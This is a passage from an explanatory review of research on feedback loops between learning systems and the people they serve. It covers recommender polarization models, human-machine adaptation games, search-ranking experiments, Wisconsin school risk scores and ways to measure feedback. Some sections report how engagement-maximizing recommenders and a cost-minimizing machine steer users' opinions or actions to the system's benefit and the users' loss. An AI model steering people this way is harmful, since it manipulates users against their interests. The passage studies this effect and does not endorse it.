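In the policing model, the districts themselves don't change. A recommender may also change what its users want, and then individuals can move apart while the average stays exactly where it was. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, give a simple example. Each user has an opinion x between 0 and 1, and each recommendation r moves it by

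x(t+1) = (1 − c)·x(t) + c·r(t),

where c is the strength of the influence. To maximise engagement, the platform recommends content with r = 1 to users above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else. One group starts evenly spread between 0.5 and 0.7, and another between 0.3 and 0.5. Any positive c leads to amplification. With c = 0.1 and groups of equal size, the gap between the groups' average opinions grows from 0.2 to 0.72 in ten rounds and approaches 1, while the average over all users remains 0.5 throughout.

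The platform can weaken this effect by sometimes recommending random content. In simulations of 100 users over 30 rounds, De Pasquale and colleagues found that more random content reduced both polarization and engagement. By their equation, though, a moderate share of random content leaves most of the gap in place. If 20% of recommendations are random, opinions hover around 0.9 and 0.1. A user can cross the middle and then drift to the other side, so their starting opinion eventually stops mattering. But with c = 0.1, the quickest way from 0.9 to below 0.5 takes six random recommendations in a row, all close to 0, which has a chance of less than 1 in 15,000.

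In another of their examples, the number of users stays constant while the mix of users changes. A platform has 495 users in group 1 and 505 in group 2. In each round, it finds something to recommend to 40% of group 1 and 50% of group 2. The rest leave, and new users replace them immediately, joining each group in proportion to its current size. If p is group 1's share, its expected share in the next round is roughly p(0.9 + 0.1p). This share falls from 49.5% to 26% in ten rounds, while the total stays at 1,000 users.

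Real recommenders have to learn opinions from clicks. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model this for one reader of a news site. The reader's opinion o lies between −1 and 1, and each headline n takes one side, −1 or 1. The opinion changes according to

o(t+1) = k·o(0) + h·o(t) + g·n(t),

where the weights for prejudice, memory and news add up to 1. The reader has a confirmation bias and clicks with probability (1 + o·n)/2, so headlines that match the opinion attract more clicks. The site shows a random headline with probability z and otherwise takes the side that has had the higher click rate so far. Headlines influence the reader whether or not they attract a click. The confirmation bias therefore affects opinions only through what the site learns from it.

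If the site settles on positive headlines, the reader's average opinion becomes

(k·o(0) + g·(1 − z)) / (k + g).

This is more extreme than the reader's original opinion whenever o(0) is between 0 and 1 − z. Suppose that prejudice and news have equal weight, 10% of headlines are random and the reader starts out neutral. The reader's average opinion then settles at 0.45 or −0.45, depending on which side attracted clicks early, and the reader clicks on 70% of headlines. With purely random headlines, the reader's average opinion would stay at 0 and the click rate would be 50%. If many readers started out neutral, about half would settle on each side, so the average opinion across all of them would barely change.

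In this model, random headlines do not erase the effect of the start, because the site compares click rates over the reader's whole history. Once the reader's opinion has settled at 0.45, positive headlines attract clicks 72.5% of the time and negative ones 27.5%, so the random headlines only confirm the site's existing estimate that positive ones get more clicks. Rossi and colleagues analysed the model mathematically and in simulations, without data from real readers. They found that more randomness makes opinions less extreme but also reduces the site's clicks.

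### Engagement on a social network

Some platform objectives are unsafe even if friends moderate each other's opinions. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) models a platform that knows every user's opinions and the whole network. Each user's opinion x moves towards their neighbours' opinions, their own inner belief and the recommended content u. Opinions on related topics also influence one another. The platform chooses u to maximise engagement, measured as x·u, minus penalties for polarization, for moving opinions away from where they would be without the platform, for strong recommendations, for recommendations far from the user's current opinion, and for showing neighbours different content.

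Write the weights of engagement and the first four penalties as w_E, w_P, w_B, w_X and w_M. If they are the same for all users and topics, the paper's condition is

w_P + w_B + w_M > (w_E + 2w_M)² / (4(w_X + w_M)).

When the engagement weight is below a certain limit, the platform's combined cost is positive for every combination of opinions and recommendations except zero, and standard control theory guarantees that the best policy keeps opinions stable, at least once constant terms such as the users' inner beliefs are set aside. If all four penalties have a weight of 1, this limit is about 2.9. Above the limit, opinions may still be stable, but optimising the platform's objective no longer ensures it.

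A simplified version of one of their examples shows what can go wrong at the limit itself. A single user has an inner belief of 0 on one topic, so the user's opinion x changes at the rate u − 2x. If w_E is 5, w_P and w_B add up to 8.5, and w_X and w_M are 0.5 each, the cost simplifies to (u − 3x)². The platform can reduce this cost to zero by always recommending content three times as extreme as the user's opinion. The opinion then grows at the rate x, without bound. Two unconnected users who start at 0.1 and −0.1 reach 0.74 and −0.74 after two units of time, while their average remains 0. The penalties on extreme opinions do not prevent this, even though their combined weight is larger than that of engagement.

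In other examples, no policy can reach the objective's best possible value, or the platform's optimal policy exists but leaves one direction of opinion unstable. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) likewise treats such conditions as design constraints that limit how much weight engagement may receive. Mariano and Frasca constructed their examples by hand and did not fit the model to users. They also assume that the network is known and fixed. Their equations place no limits on opinions, so unlimited growth in the model is best read as a sign that opinions would move to whatever extreme the platform's content allows.

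### Recommenders that learn tastes while changing them

Most recommendation algorithms assume that tastes are fixed. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) study one such algorithm, a linear bandit, serving a user whose tastes change. Each item k has a list of attributes w_k, the user's taste v is a list of the same length, and the user's rating is w_k·v plus noise. The algorithm estimates v from past ratings and recommends item k with a probability proportional to exp(a·w_k·estimate). A larger a makes it rely more on its estimate and explore less. Each recommendation pulls the user's taste towards the recommended item, by an amount that shrinks over time.

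When the process settles, the estimate equals the taste, and the taste equals the average of the items that the algorithm recommends. Only one taste can satisfy this condition if

a < 2/‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the table of item attributes can stretch a vector. Above this value there may be several, and the user's initial taste influences which one the process reaches.

With two items, at 1 and −1, the limit is a = 1, and a settled taste satisfies v = tanh(a·v). If a is 0.5, every user ends up at 0, with no preference between the items. If a is 2, users end up near 0.96 or −0.96. The estimate is eventually correct in both cases, so an operator who checks only prediction accuracy would see no difference between a recommender that leaves users neutral and one that divides them. The limit is exact in this example, but it can also be much stricter than necessary. For a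 set of three items, the formula guarantees a single outcome only for a below 1, but in the simulations by Lankireddy and colleagues, users with three different initial tastes still converged to the same point at a = 7 and ended up at different points at a = 8.

How fast tastes change relative to the algorithm's estimate of them affects the path but not the possible end points. When many users share one algorithm, those who use it most tend to influence the others' tastes, because their ratings shape what it recommends to everyone. These results come from theory and simulation alone.

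In 2021, Kalimeris and colleagues published a model of preference amplification at Facebook. Its recommender is similar to matrix factorization, which gives each user and each item a short list of numbers and predicts a high rating when the two lists match. In the model, users gradually drift towards what the system recommends, and the system refits its lists to their new behaviour. According to Lankireddy and colleagues, the model predicts higher engagement but also echo chambers and less diverse preferences. Kalimeris and colleagues also used data from a large video recommender to evaluate a remedy, and found that showing less potentially objectionable content could raise engagement by up to 2%. That result concerns only the remedy, so the drift of users' tastes is still an assumption of the model.

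## Do real people respond as the theorems assume?

Most of the loops above use a formula to represent how people respond. The convergence theorem requires the real response to be weak enough, to change smoothly with the model, and to stay the same over time. Researchers have tested some of these conditions in online games, where they set the participants' goals, and in the field, where people have their own.

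### A game between a person and a machine

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, ran three experiments in which a person and a machine adapted to each other. Each had 20 participants, whom the researchers recruited online and paid $2 for 10 to 14 minutes. A participant moved a cursor sideways to set an action h between −1 and 1, and tried to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar showed the participant's cost, which also depended on a hidden action m that the machine chose:

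c_H = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125.

The machine's own cost was

c_M = m²/2 + h² − hm = (m − h)²/2 + h²/2.

For any given h, the machine does best by setting m equal to h. It is therefore much like a platform that predicts behaviour and minimises squared error, except that it also does better when the person stays near 0.

If the machine keeps m fixed, the person's best action is h = m/3 − 2/15. This has the same form as the watch-time equation, with b = 1/3 and s = −2/15, so retraining should settle at s/(1 − b) = −0.2. That point is also the game's Nash equilibrium.

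In the first experiment, the machine moved m a fraction α of the way towards h at every update, and the researchers tried seven values of α from 0 to 1. When α was 0, the machine stayed at −0.2 and participants settled close to that value. When α was 1, the machine copied the participant immediately, and participants settled close to +0.2.

This happens because copying changes what the participant experiences. If m always equals h, the participant's cost becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader chooses an action knowing how a follower will reply. Participants couldn't see the machine's reply, but the bar reflected it. If they had followed only the slope of their cost at the machine's current action, the machine's speed would not have changed where the game settled.

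This is a problem for the distribution map, which assumes that people's behaviour depends only on the model in front of them. By the cost formula, a person should choose −0.07 if the machine is frozen at 0.2, but stay at 0.2 if the machine has followed them there. For each unit that m moves, people should move a third of a unit in the same direction if the machine is frozen, but a fifth of a unit in the opposite direction if it copies them and the researchers add a constant to its action. The second experiment began by measuring the response to the copying machine, and the result was statistically compatible with the prediction. An operator who measures b with a frozen model may therefore get the wrong answer for a model that updates while people are using it.

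### When the machine learns how people respond

In the other two experiments, the machine chose a rule m = Lh + constant and adjusted that rule between trials.

In the second experiment, the machine played two trials with slightly different constants and compared how far the participant's action and its own had moved. It used this comparison to estimate how the participant responds, then switched to the best rule for that estimate. Participants adapted to the new rule, and the cycle ran for ten rounds. In theory, each round roughly halves the distance to the predicted equilibrium. The final slopes of both players' responses matched the prediction. Their final actions had moved most of the way to the equilibrium but still differed measurably from it, although ten rounds should have been enough.

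In the third experiment, the machine didn't estimate people's responses at all. It played two trials with slightly different slopes L, compared its own cost in each, and moved L in the cheaper direction. A participant who responds optimally to m = Lh chooses

h = (22L − 10)/(35L² − 50L + 75),

which is 0.2 at the starting slope of 1 and 0 at a slope of 5/11. The machine's cost is zero when both actions are 0, so it gains by moving towards 5/11. By the end, the researchers could not distinguish its cost from the lowest possible value, although its slope still differed from 5/11.

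The equilibria that the researchers calculated imply these costs:

| Machine's behaviour | Person's action | Machine's action | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Copies the person immediately | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Best-responds to its estimate of the person | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Adjusts its rule to lower its own cost | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

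The machine that modelled people accurately more than doubled its own cost, and the participants benefited. The third machine, which experimented on people, reached its own optimum and left them worse off, though they still did better than against a machine that never moved. In the terms of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, the third machine was steering. It needed only its own costs and ten pairs of 20-second trials, and the participants responded in their own best interest throughout.

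Chasnov and colleagues repeated the third experiment with a different starting slope and with nine different optima for the machine. They also repeated all three experiments with non-quadratic cost functions. Behaviour again shifted towards the predicted points. The main uncertainty is statistical, because with 20 people per experiment, a test that finds no difference from the prediction could easily miss a gap of half a standard deviation.

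### The effect of the display

A follow-up, *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024), suggests that people's responses also depend on what the screen shows them. It used a similar game in which the person and the machine each controlled two numbers. The Nash equilibrium was at −0.25 on both of the person's axes, and the Stackelberg equilibrium was at +0.25. One group of 30 saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. Another group of 30 saw a 7 × 7 grid of shaded dots around the cursor, which showed what nearby actions would cost if the machine's action stayed the same. Each trial lasted 25 seconds, and the machine adapted at one of five speeds.

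In both groups, faster machines moved people from near the Nash equilibrium towards the Stackelberg equilibrium. With the circle, the typical participant was near 0 at a middle speed, about halfway between the two equilibria, so the response changed gradually with speed. The grid shifted people back towards the Nash equilibrium. Isa and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the grid more when the machine was slow, because the grid's shading then predicted fairly well what would happen if they moved. With a fast machine, the cursor's colour changed unexpectedly as they moved, and they may have relied on that colour instead.

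The costs and the machine's rule were the same in these groups. Redesigning an interface may therefore change the sensitivity ε without retraining anything, and earlier estimates of ε may no longer apply.

### From one person to a population

These experiments support one part of the theory quite well. Given a clear goal and immediate feedback, people find a good response within seconds, and simple mathematics predicts roughly where they will settle. But the researchers chose the participants' goal and held it fixed, so the experiments can't show whether using a system for months changes what people want. Each participant in the first experiment played for just over nine minutes in total. Participants also had no alternative product to switch to and no contact with one another.

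Each participant also had a machine to themselves. One viewer hardly affects a model that a platform trains on millions of people, so viewers have little reason to act as leaders. The theorem's assumption that people respond to a fixed model may be more realistic for them. A feed that adapts to each account separately is closer to the game, because a viewer can act as a leader by skipping an enjoyable video to avoid getting twenty more like it.

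Brain and muscle interfaces would be a natural place to study longer co-adaptation, because both the user and the decoder that translates the user's signals into movement can learn. Chasnov and colleagues present these interfaces as a possible application, but note that earlier game-theoretic work in this area assumed how people adapt to an adaptive machine without testing it. Their evidence comes from computer mice and touchscreens. Isa and colleagues name muscle sensors as future work. Results from a cursor may not carry over to a user who must learn to produce an unfamiliar signal, tires during a session, and has no bar that displays the cost.

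### How much the order of search results matters

In field experiments, researchers have less control over people's goals but can observe ordinary behaviour. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how strongly the order of search results affects clicks. They built a browser extension that rearranged Google and Bing result pages before the user saw them. For each query, it chose at random between leaving the page alone and making one of several changes, such as swapping the top two results. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants produced 45,625 usable clicks, almost all on Google.

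Moving the first result down one place cut its click rate from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. Some pages also had adverts or shopping boxes above the results. On pages with shopping boxes, a one-place drop and this extra content together removed 66% of the first result's clicks.

These responses are large, but they don't translate directly into a value of ε, because the extension changed the page without changing the parameters of Google's model. The researchers instead measured performative power, the largest average change in outcomes that a platform can cause by choosing among a given set of actions.

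For a single query, the response is also abrupt, because when two results have almost equal scores, a tiny change in the model can swap them and shift a large share of the clicks. Averaged over millions of queries, the response may still be fairly smooth, because a small change in the model swaps only a few pairs. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that order mattered more for queries with more candidate results, and suspect that the top results for those queries are closer in relevance. If so, people respond most strongly to order on the queries where a small model update is most likely to change it. The researchers caution that this comparison between queries is not causal.

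Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. If a search engine ranked results by raw clicks, its own data would therefore seem to confirm each of these orders, much like the video platform whose promotion cutoff makes both high and low predictions come true. Relevance still had some influence. Google's original first result got more clicks in first place than other results did when moved there, so a search engine could recover some information about relevance by comparing clicks at the same position.

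The size of the effect varies between settings. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an older observational estimate for search adverts, in which the top slot gets 0.0048 more clicks per impression than the second, or 21% of the second slot's average. An advert that drops from first to second would therefore lose about 17% of its clicks, compared with 44% for the first search result. But Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the European Commission reported an effect similar to theirs for a two-place drop in Britain, which makes it less likely that their small sample of personal contacts was very unusual.

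It is harder to tell whether the response stays constant. The analysis assumes that rearranging one page doesn't affect what a user does on later pages, and the researchers kept the changes small to make this plausible. A permanent change could have a different effect if, for instance, people gradually learned to trust the top result less. Users can react to worse results fairly quickly. An earlier Bing experiment, which featured in the European Commission's case against Google, ended after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

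### Search after AI summaries

The product has also changed since January 2024. Google now shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that users clicked on a result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. This comparison is observational, and queries that trigger a summary may differ from those that don't. But *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates that the summaries caused a substantial relative fall in search traffic to English Wikipedia. It also cites a two-week field experiment by Agarwal and Sen with 1,000 users, in which the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results.

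The effect differs between sites. The Wikipedia study contrasts its result with earlier evidence that the summaries increased engagement on Reddit. An operator who had carefully measured in 2023 how users responded to search rankings would therefore have had good reason to measure it again, even if users' tastes had not changed.

An experiment at *The Washington Post* comes closer to measuring lasting effects because it assigned readers, rather than individual queries, to different versions of the search page. Its results can therefore include habits that readers formed during the experiment, which randomising every query would miss. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's site between October 1 and November 7, 2024. The newspaper gave 10,922 of them an AI answer above the usual results, with links to up to five articles. The study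 concludes that such answers diversified readers' collective attention. But the experiment compared two fixed versions of the page, so it doesn't show how readers respond to a system that keeps retraining on their behaviour.

### The cutoff in Wisconsin schools

The example of the school with a cutoff for extra help, where retraining never settles, has a real counterpart in Wisconsin. From 2012 to 2023, the state ran a system that predicted each middle-school student's probability of graduating on time and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* treats the jump at the system's cutoff as established, but the original study presents it more cautiously.

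Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared students whose scores lay within 0.01 of a cutoff between risk labels. Students just above and just below a cutoff are almost alike, so a difference in their graduation rates probably comes from the label. A high-risk label instead of a moderate one was estimated to raise the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), and a moderate label instead of a low one by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect on graduation.

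Even if it does, the feedback is weak across the whole population. Of some 215,000 students, about 940 fell within each 0.01 of score around the high-risk cutoff and about 1,370 around the other. If the estimates are right, adding 0.01 to everyone's predicted probability would change enough labels to prevent about 75 graduations, or 0.035% of all students, so the feedback strength b is about −0.035. At the upper ends of both intervals, it would be about −0.1. These figures somewhat understate the feedback, because the comparison covers only districts that used the system while the total covers all districts, but they are far from −1.

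A jump in individual responses therefore doesn't necessarily produce a jump in the distribution map. In the mathematical example, all students have the same prediction, so they cross the cutoff together. In Wisconsin, scores were spread out, so a small shift would have moved only a few students across the cutoff. This smoothing depends on many people sharing one model. If a platform fits a separate prediction for each viewer, each viewer's loop keeps its own cutoff.

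It is unknown whether the schools' response was constant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state neither told schools how to act on the scores nor systematically recorded what they did. Schools could have responded differently from one another, or changed their response from year to year, and the data would not show it.

The loop was also very slow. The state trained new models every year, but each model could learn only from students who had already reached graduation age. The 2020–21 model for eighth-graders learned from students who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16. The first available scores date from 2013–14, so by the same pattern, the 2018–19 model was the first to learn from students whom the system had scored. The eighth-graders that model scored were due to graduate in 2023, the system's last year. The system therefore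 completed little more than one full round of feedback in eleven years.

The scores were also far from performatively stable. Among White students with a score of about 0.35, roughly 80% graduated on time. A stable model would not have an error this easy to correct, and the labels' estimated effect of a few percentage points is much too small to explain the gap. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues consider the error benign because the scores still ranked students by risk fairly well, although non-White students tended to get more favourable scores than equally at-risk White students and could therefore miss out on help.

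### How little long-run evidence there is

Few studies follow people and an adaptive system for more than one round. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviewed 50 works on systems that adapt to people or on the components of such systems. Of these, 23 used a single-shot design, with no adaptation in either direction. Only 7 involved mutual adaptation, and only 11 observed people for more than one episode. Of the 12 works on groups, only 2 used a detailed model of the group's state to decide how to intervene.

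Moghaddam and Alipour selected works to cover as many mechanisms as possible, and their corpus includes benchmarks and theory as well as experiments, so these counts are not a census of the field. Still, they searched specifically for work on feedback between people and AI, so long-run studies should, if anything, be overrepresented.

A single episode can show how strongly people respond to one model, but not whether they would respond the same way to the next model or to the same one a year later. Even a loop that meets the theorem's conditions may need dozens of rounds of retraining to settle. One team game in the review lasted thirty rounds, but those were rounds of play, not retraining.

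## Can the conditions be checked from data?

In a fixed environment, an operator can calculate the feedback strength b from two rounds of retraining. Each new prediction in the watch-time loop equals s + b·f, where f is the previous prediction, so each change in the prediction is b times the one before. If the predictions are 0, 2 and 3 minutes, they change by 2 and then by 1, and dividing the second change by the first gives a b of 0.5. It follows that s is 2 and the stable point is 4. Hardt proves that any two successive updates are enough if the first one changes the model. The method also works when the loop doesn't converge, so an operator who sees predictions of 0, 2 and 4.4 can calculate that b is 1.2 early enough to stop the loop. If b differs between videos, the operator can do the same division for each video.

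This assumes exact averages. With b = 0.5 and s = 2, the first change is 2 minutes and the eighth is less than 0.02. If the sampling error is about 0.02 minutes, the ratio of the latest two changes is mostly noise, so feedback is hardest to measure this way once the loop has settled.

### When the environment drifts

If s also changes between rounds, then

next change = b × last change + change in s.

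Suppose the last change was 1 minute. If b is 1.1 and s falls by 0.4, the next change is 0.7 minutes, so an unstable loop appears to contract. A stable loop can also look unstable, since the next change is 1.2 minutes if b is 0.5 and s rises by 0.7. A change in b can distort the ratio even more, because b multiplies the whole prediction. If the prediction has just gone from 10 to 11 minutes and b rises from 0.5 to 0.55, the next change is 1.05 minutes, even though the loop is stable at both values of b.

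A longer record doesn't solve the problem. If s rises by the same amount every round, the ratio of successive changes approaches 1 for every b between −1 and 1. More generally, any series of predictions fits any value of b if s is free to vary. The predictions 0, 2, 3 and 3.5 fit b = 0.5 with s fixed at 2, and also b = 1.1 with s falling from 2 to 0.8 and then to 0.2. Hardt concludes that successive changes cannot isolate the feedback without further restrictions on how s and b evolve. Those restrictions have to come from outside the series of predictions.

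### Why data cannot cap the sensitivity

The convergence theorem depends on the sensitivity ε, which is a worst case over all pairs of models, so knowing the value of b at one moment is not enough. An operator who has deployed two models can estimate how far the data moved between them and divide by the distance between the models. The largest ratio observed is only a lower bound on ε, because an untested pair may have a higher one.

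The gap between the estimated sensitivity and the true ε can be infinite. If the platform that promotes only videos with predictions above 3 minutes has tried only predictions between 1 and 2.9 minutes, viewers have watched for 1 minute every time, so the estimated sensitivity is zero. The true ε is infinite because of the jump at 3 minutes.

Even the lower bound can be wrong. If the operator deployed the two models in different months, outside drift contributes to the measured movement. Finite samples also differ even when they come from the same distribution, so the raw distance between them tends to overstate how far the data moved.

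To get an upper bound, the operator has to assume something about untried models, for instance that the response is linear or that its slope changes only gradually. Alternatively, the operator can make a narrower claim by restricting retraining to a limited range of models. The contraction proof still works, and ε has to hold only within that range. But retraining may stop at the edge of the range only because it can go no further, as with the runaway platform and its 60-minute cap.

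### What existing users reveal about future ones

A platform can experiment only on its current users, but the results need to hold for people who join later. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fisher-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study a model that an operator trains on a sample of people who react to it and then releases to a whole population. They bound the model's loss in the population using the sensitivity, the sample size and the share of the sample that changes in response to the predictions.

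The proofs have to cover cases where people in the sample behave as the model predicts but the wider population does not. For example, a navigation company might test a model on San Francisco drivers who trust the app and behave as it predicts, then release it across the Bay Area, where drivers do the opposite. Retraining on the San Francisco drivers would make the model look better while moving it further from one that works across the Bay Area.

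Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bounds with German employment records, where a predicted risk of long-term unemployment can lead to a place in a training programme. One sample contained 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them. With 95% confidence, the retrained model's loss in the population sampled would exceed its training loss by at most 0.302. This is a wide margin, since a model that gave everyone even odds would have a loss of 0.693. Only 0.012 of the margin comes from the limited sample size and the other 0.29 comes from the people who changed, so a larger sample in which the same share of people changed would barely narrow it.

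In a second sample of 41,585 people, the researchers simulated giving training places to between 1% and 50% of them and assumed that the training always worked. The bound widened as the share of people trained grew. They describe this as a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it.

Retraining on a reacting sample can still be useful. If the contraction ratio is 1 or more, the first model, trained before anyone reacted, has the tightest guarantee for new users. But the later rounds give a better estimate of how many people react, which tightens the first model's guarantee.

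These bounds cannot verify the theorem's conditions, because they assume a finite ε. They also assume a random sample of the population, which an app's early users seldom are. The count of 1,816 probably includes people whose circumstances changed for reasons unrelated to any prediction. Rodemann and colleagues present the study as an illustration, since a real application would need historical records of the predictions, and these are usually unavailable.

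### Changing the model on purpose

An experiment can separate feedback from drift by varying the model at random. Suppose the platform's current prediction is 4 minutes. For half the viewers, chosen at random, the platform ranks videos as though the prediction were 4.5, and for the rest as though it were 3.5. With s = 2 and b = 0.5, the first group watches for 4.25 minutes and the second for 3.75. Dividing the half-minute gap by the one-minute difference in predictions gives b. If s changes that week, it changes for both groups and cancels out.

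The platform needs more viewers when the variation is smaller. Suppose one viewer's watch time has a standard deviation of 5 minutes. If predictions differ by one minute between groups, each group needs 20,000 viewers to separate a b of 0.9 from a b of 1 by two standard errors. A difference of 0.1 minutes would disturb viewers much less but would require two million per group.

Randomising videos instead of viewers can give the wrong answer, because videos compete for attention. If every viewer has a fixed viewing time, raising the predictions for half the videos takes viewing away from the other half. Comparing the halves would then show strong feedback, even though raising all the predictions would leave total viewing unchanged.

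When a model has many parameters, feedback can also be strong in a direction the experiment doesn't test. In population A of the comedy and music example, an experiment that varied only the comedy predictions would have detected no feedback. Nobody can test millions of parameters one at a time, and varying them all at random measures a response closer to the typical one than to the worst.

Duration matters as well, because a one-week experiment misses any habits that viewers form later.

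### Holding some users out

The platform can measure effects that build up over many rounds by keeping some viewers on a frozen reference, a copy of the model that it never updates. The predictions for these viewers stay the same, so if b is constant, any change in their watch time equals the change in s. The platform can subtract this change before calculating the ratio.

This resolves both misleading cases above. When s falls by 0.4, held-out viewers watch 0.4 minutes less. Adding 0.4 back to the observed change of 0.7 gives 1.1, the true b. When s rises by 0.7, subtracting 0.7 from 1.2 gives 0.5. If b may change too, the operator needs two frozen groups with different predictions and can work out b in each round from the gap between them.

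The calculation assumes that the rest of the platform doesn't affect the held-out viewers. This fails if they watch what their friends recommend, or if creators make different videos because of what the adapting model promotes. Suppose b is 1.1, s is constant and the last change was 1 minute. The other viewers then watch 1.1 minutes more. If 30% of this spills over to the held-out group, their watch time rises by 0.33 minutes. The operator mistakes this rise for outside drift and calculates a b of 0.77, so the spillover makes a runaway loop appear stable. The problem is worse on a road network, because drivers with a frozen navigation model sit in the same traffic as everyone else. Holding out whole cities would reduce the spillover but would leave fewer independent groups to compare.

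Both kinds of experiment make the service worse for some users. Random variation deliberately shows some people a worse ranking, and held-out users keep a model that becomes more outdated every month. That may be acceptable for video recommendations, but a bank would have to approve loans it expects to default or refuse loans it expects to be repaid. Rodemann and colleagues call randomisation and control groups luxuries that are often unavailable when an operator deploys a model across a whole system.

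### A test for self-caused drift

A simpler aim is to find out whether the model causes any of the drift. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this, called CheckerBoard, in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*. The test divides a feature's range into blocks and replaces the model's predictions with labels that alternate between 0 and 1 from block to block, regardless of the correct answers. After a set number of cases, called a trial, it swaps all the labels.

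If predictions are self-fulfilling, a kind of case becomes more common while its block carries the label that encourages it, and this effect moves when the labels swap. Drift from outside causes should not follow the swaps. For each class, the test measures the change in the density of cases between the start and end of each trial. It then uses a standard statistical test to compare these changes between periods of correct and incorrect labels.

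The main experiments used artificial streams of 100,000 single-feature cases and trials of 1,000 cases. Every prediction that matched a class's trigger made similar cases more likely to appear later. CheckerBoard detected feedback more often when the feedback was stronger or the trials were longer. Sudden outside changes did little harm unless they came more than once per trial. Gradual drift also did little harm in the simulations, but the researchers point out that a cluster of cases drifting from one block to the next within a trial could cause a false alarm or hide real feedback.

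The test raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs without feedback, depending on the setting. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but they set the significance level at 1% for each test, so the false-alarm rate in the worst settings was far above that level.

They also compared CheckerBoard with two conventional drift detectors, ADWIN and DDM. ADWIN, which monitored the features here, did better than CheckerBoard when the deployed model itself produced strong feedback, but it cannot distinguish drift caused by the model from drift caused by something else. DDM, which monitors the error rate, missed the feedback in every setting, because self-fulfilling predictions don't necessarily increase a model's errors and here could even reduce them.

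No datasets with known self-caused drift exist, so for a more realistic test the researchers added artificial feedback to three public datasets. Detection was nearly perfect on 3,276 water quality records and 4,269 loan records for all but the weakest feedback. On 284,807 credit card transactions, only 0.172% of them in the rarer class, detection failed at every feedback strength. This is a serious limitation because prediction is often used for rare outcomes such as fraud and loan default.

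The test also needs control over many of the predictions. When a simple threshold model handled even a quarter of the cases, detection dropped noticeably. That model quickly pushed the data to a stable state, leaving no more drift to detect. An operator therefore has to run the test before the loop settles. While it runs, each block carries the wrong label for any given class about half the time, which would be unacceptable for hospital patients.

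A positive result shows that feedback exists, but the stability condition depends on its strength. In the simulations, strength is a weight the researchers added to each cluster, and they say it is unclear how this translates to real systems. In the watch-time loop, the test might show that b is not zero without showing whether it is below 1.

### A precedent from adaptive control

Engineers faced a similar gap between proof and practice in adaptive control. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs, because its designers don't know exactly how the machine it controls, called the plant, will respond. Around 1980, several groups proved that such controllers were stable. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), the proofs for systems updated in discrete steps required the designer to know the order of the plant's equations, the plant's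 delay, the sign of its response to the controller and a lower limit on the size of that response. They also excluded plants with certain unstable internal behaviour, and the basic results assumed no disturbances.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, objected that no physical plant meets such conditions. Every machine has fast vibrations or delays that its designers leave out of the equations. They simulated the plant

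2/(p + 1) · 229/(p² + 30p + 229),

where p stands for differentiation with respect to time. The controller's design covered only the first factor, a plant that takes about a second to respond. The second factor adds a heavily damped response that dies out about 15 times faster and hardly affects slow signals.

The controller had to make the plant follow a simple model, 3/(p + 3), driven by the reference signal

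0.3 + 1.85·sin(16.1t).

At this frequency, about 2.6 cycles per second, the controlled plant's output lagged half a cycle behind its input. A correction that arrives half a cycle late reinforces the error it was meant to cancel. The oscillation and the controller's settings grew steadily until the system became unstable. The researchers observed no instability with a signal of similar size at half the frequency.

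Keeping the signals slow was not enough to ensure stability. In another simulation, the reference was constant and a small oscillation disturbed the measured output. For a long time the output seemed to have settled with a small error, while one of the controller's settings drifted until the system became unstable. The setting drifted because the update rule adds up the product of the error and the measured signals, and a persistent disturbance keeps adding to this sum. Rohrs and colleagues found that a smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to failure grows with the inverse square of the disturbance's size, so halving the disturbance makes the failure take four times as long.

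### Varied inputs and bounded errors

In a commentary printed with the 1985 journal version by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, Karl Johan Åström offered a different explanation. A constant reference signal can determine only one setting, but the controller was adjusting two. Many pairs of settings therefore fit the data equally well, and disturbances can push the controller from one pair to another until it reaches an unstable one. The remedy is persistent excitation, meaning a reference signal that keeps varying enough to determine every setting. Åström recommended monitoring the variation and, if there is too little, either adding some or switching adaptation off.

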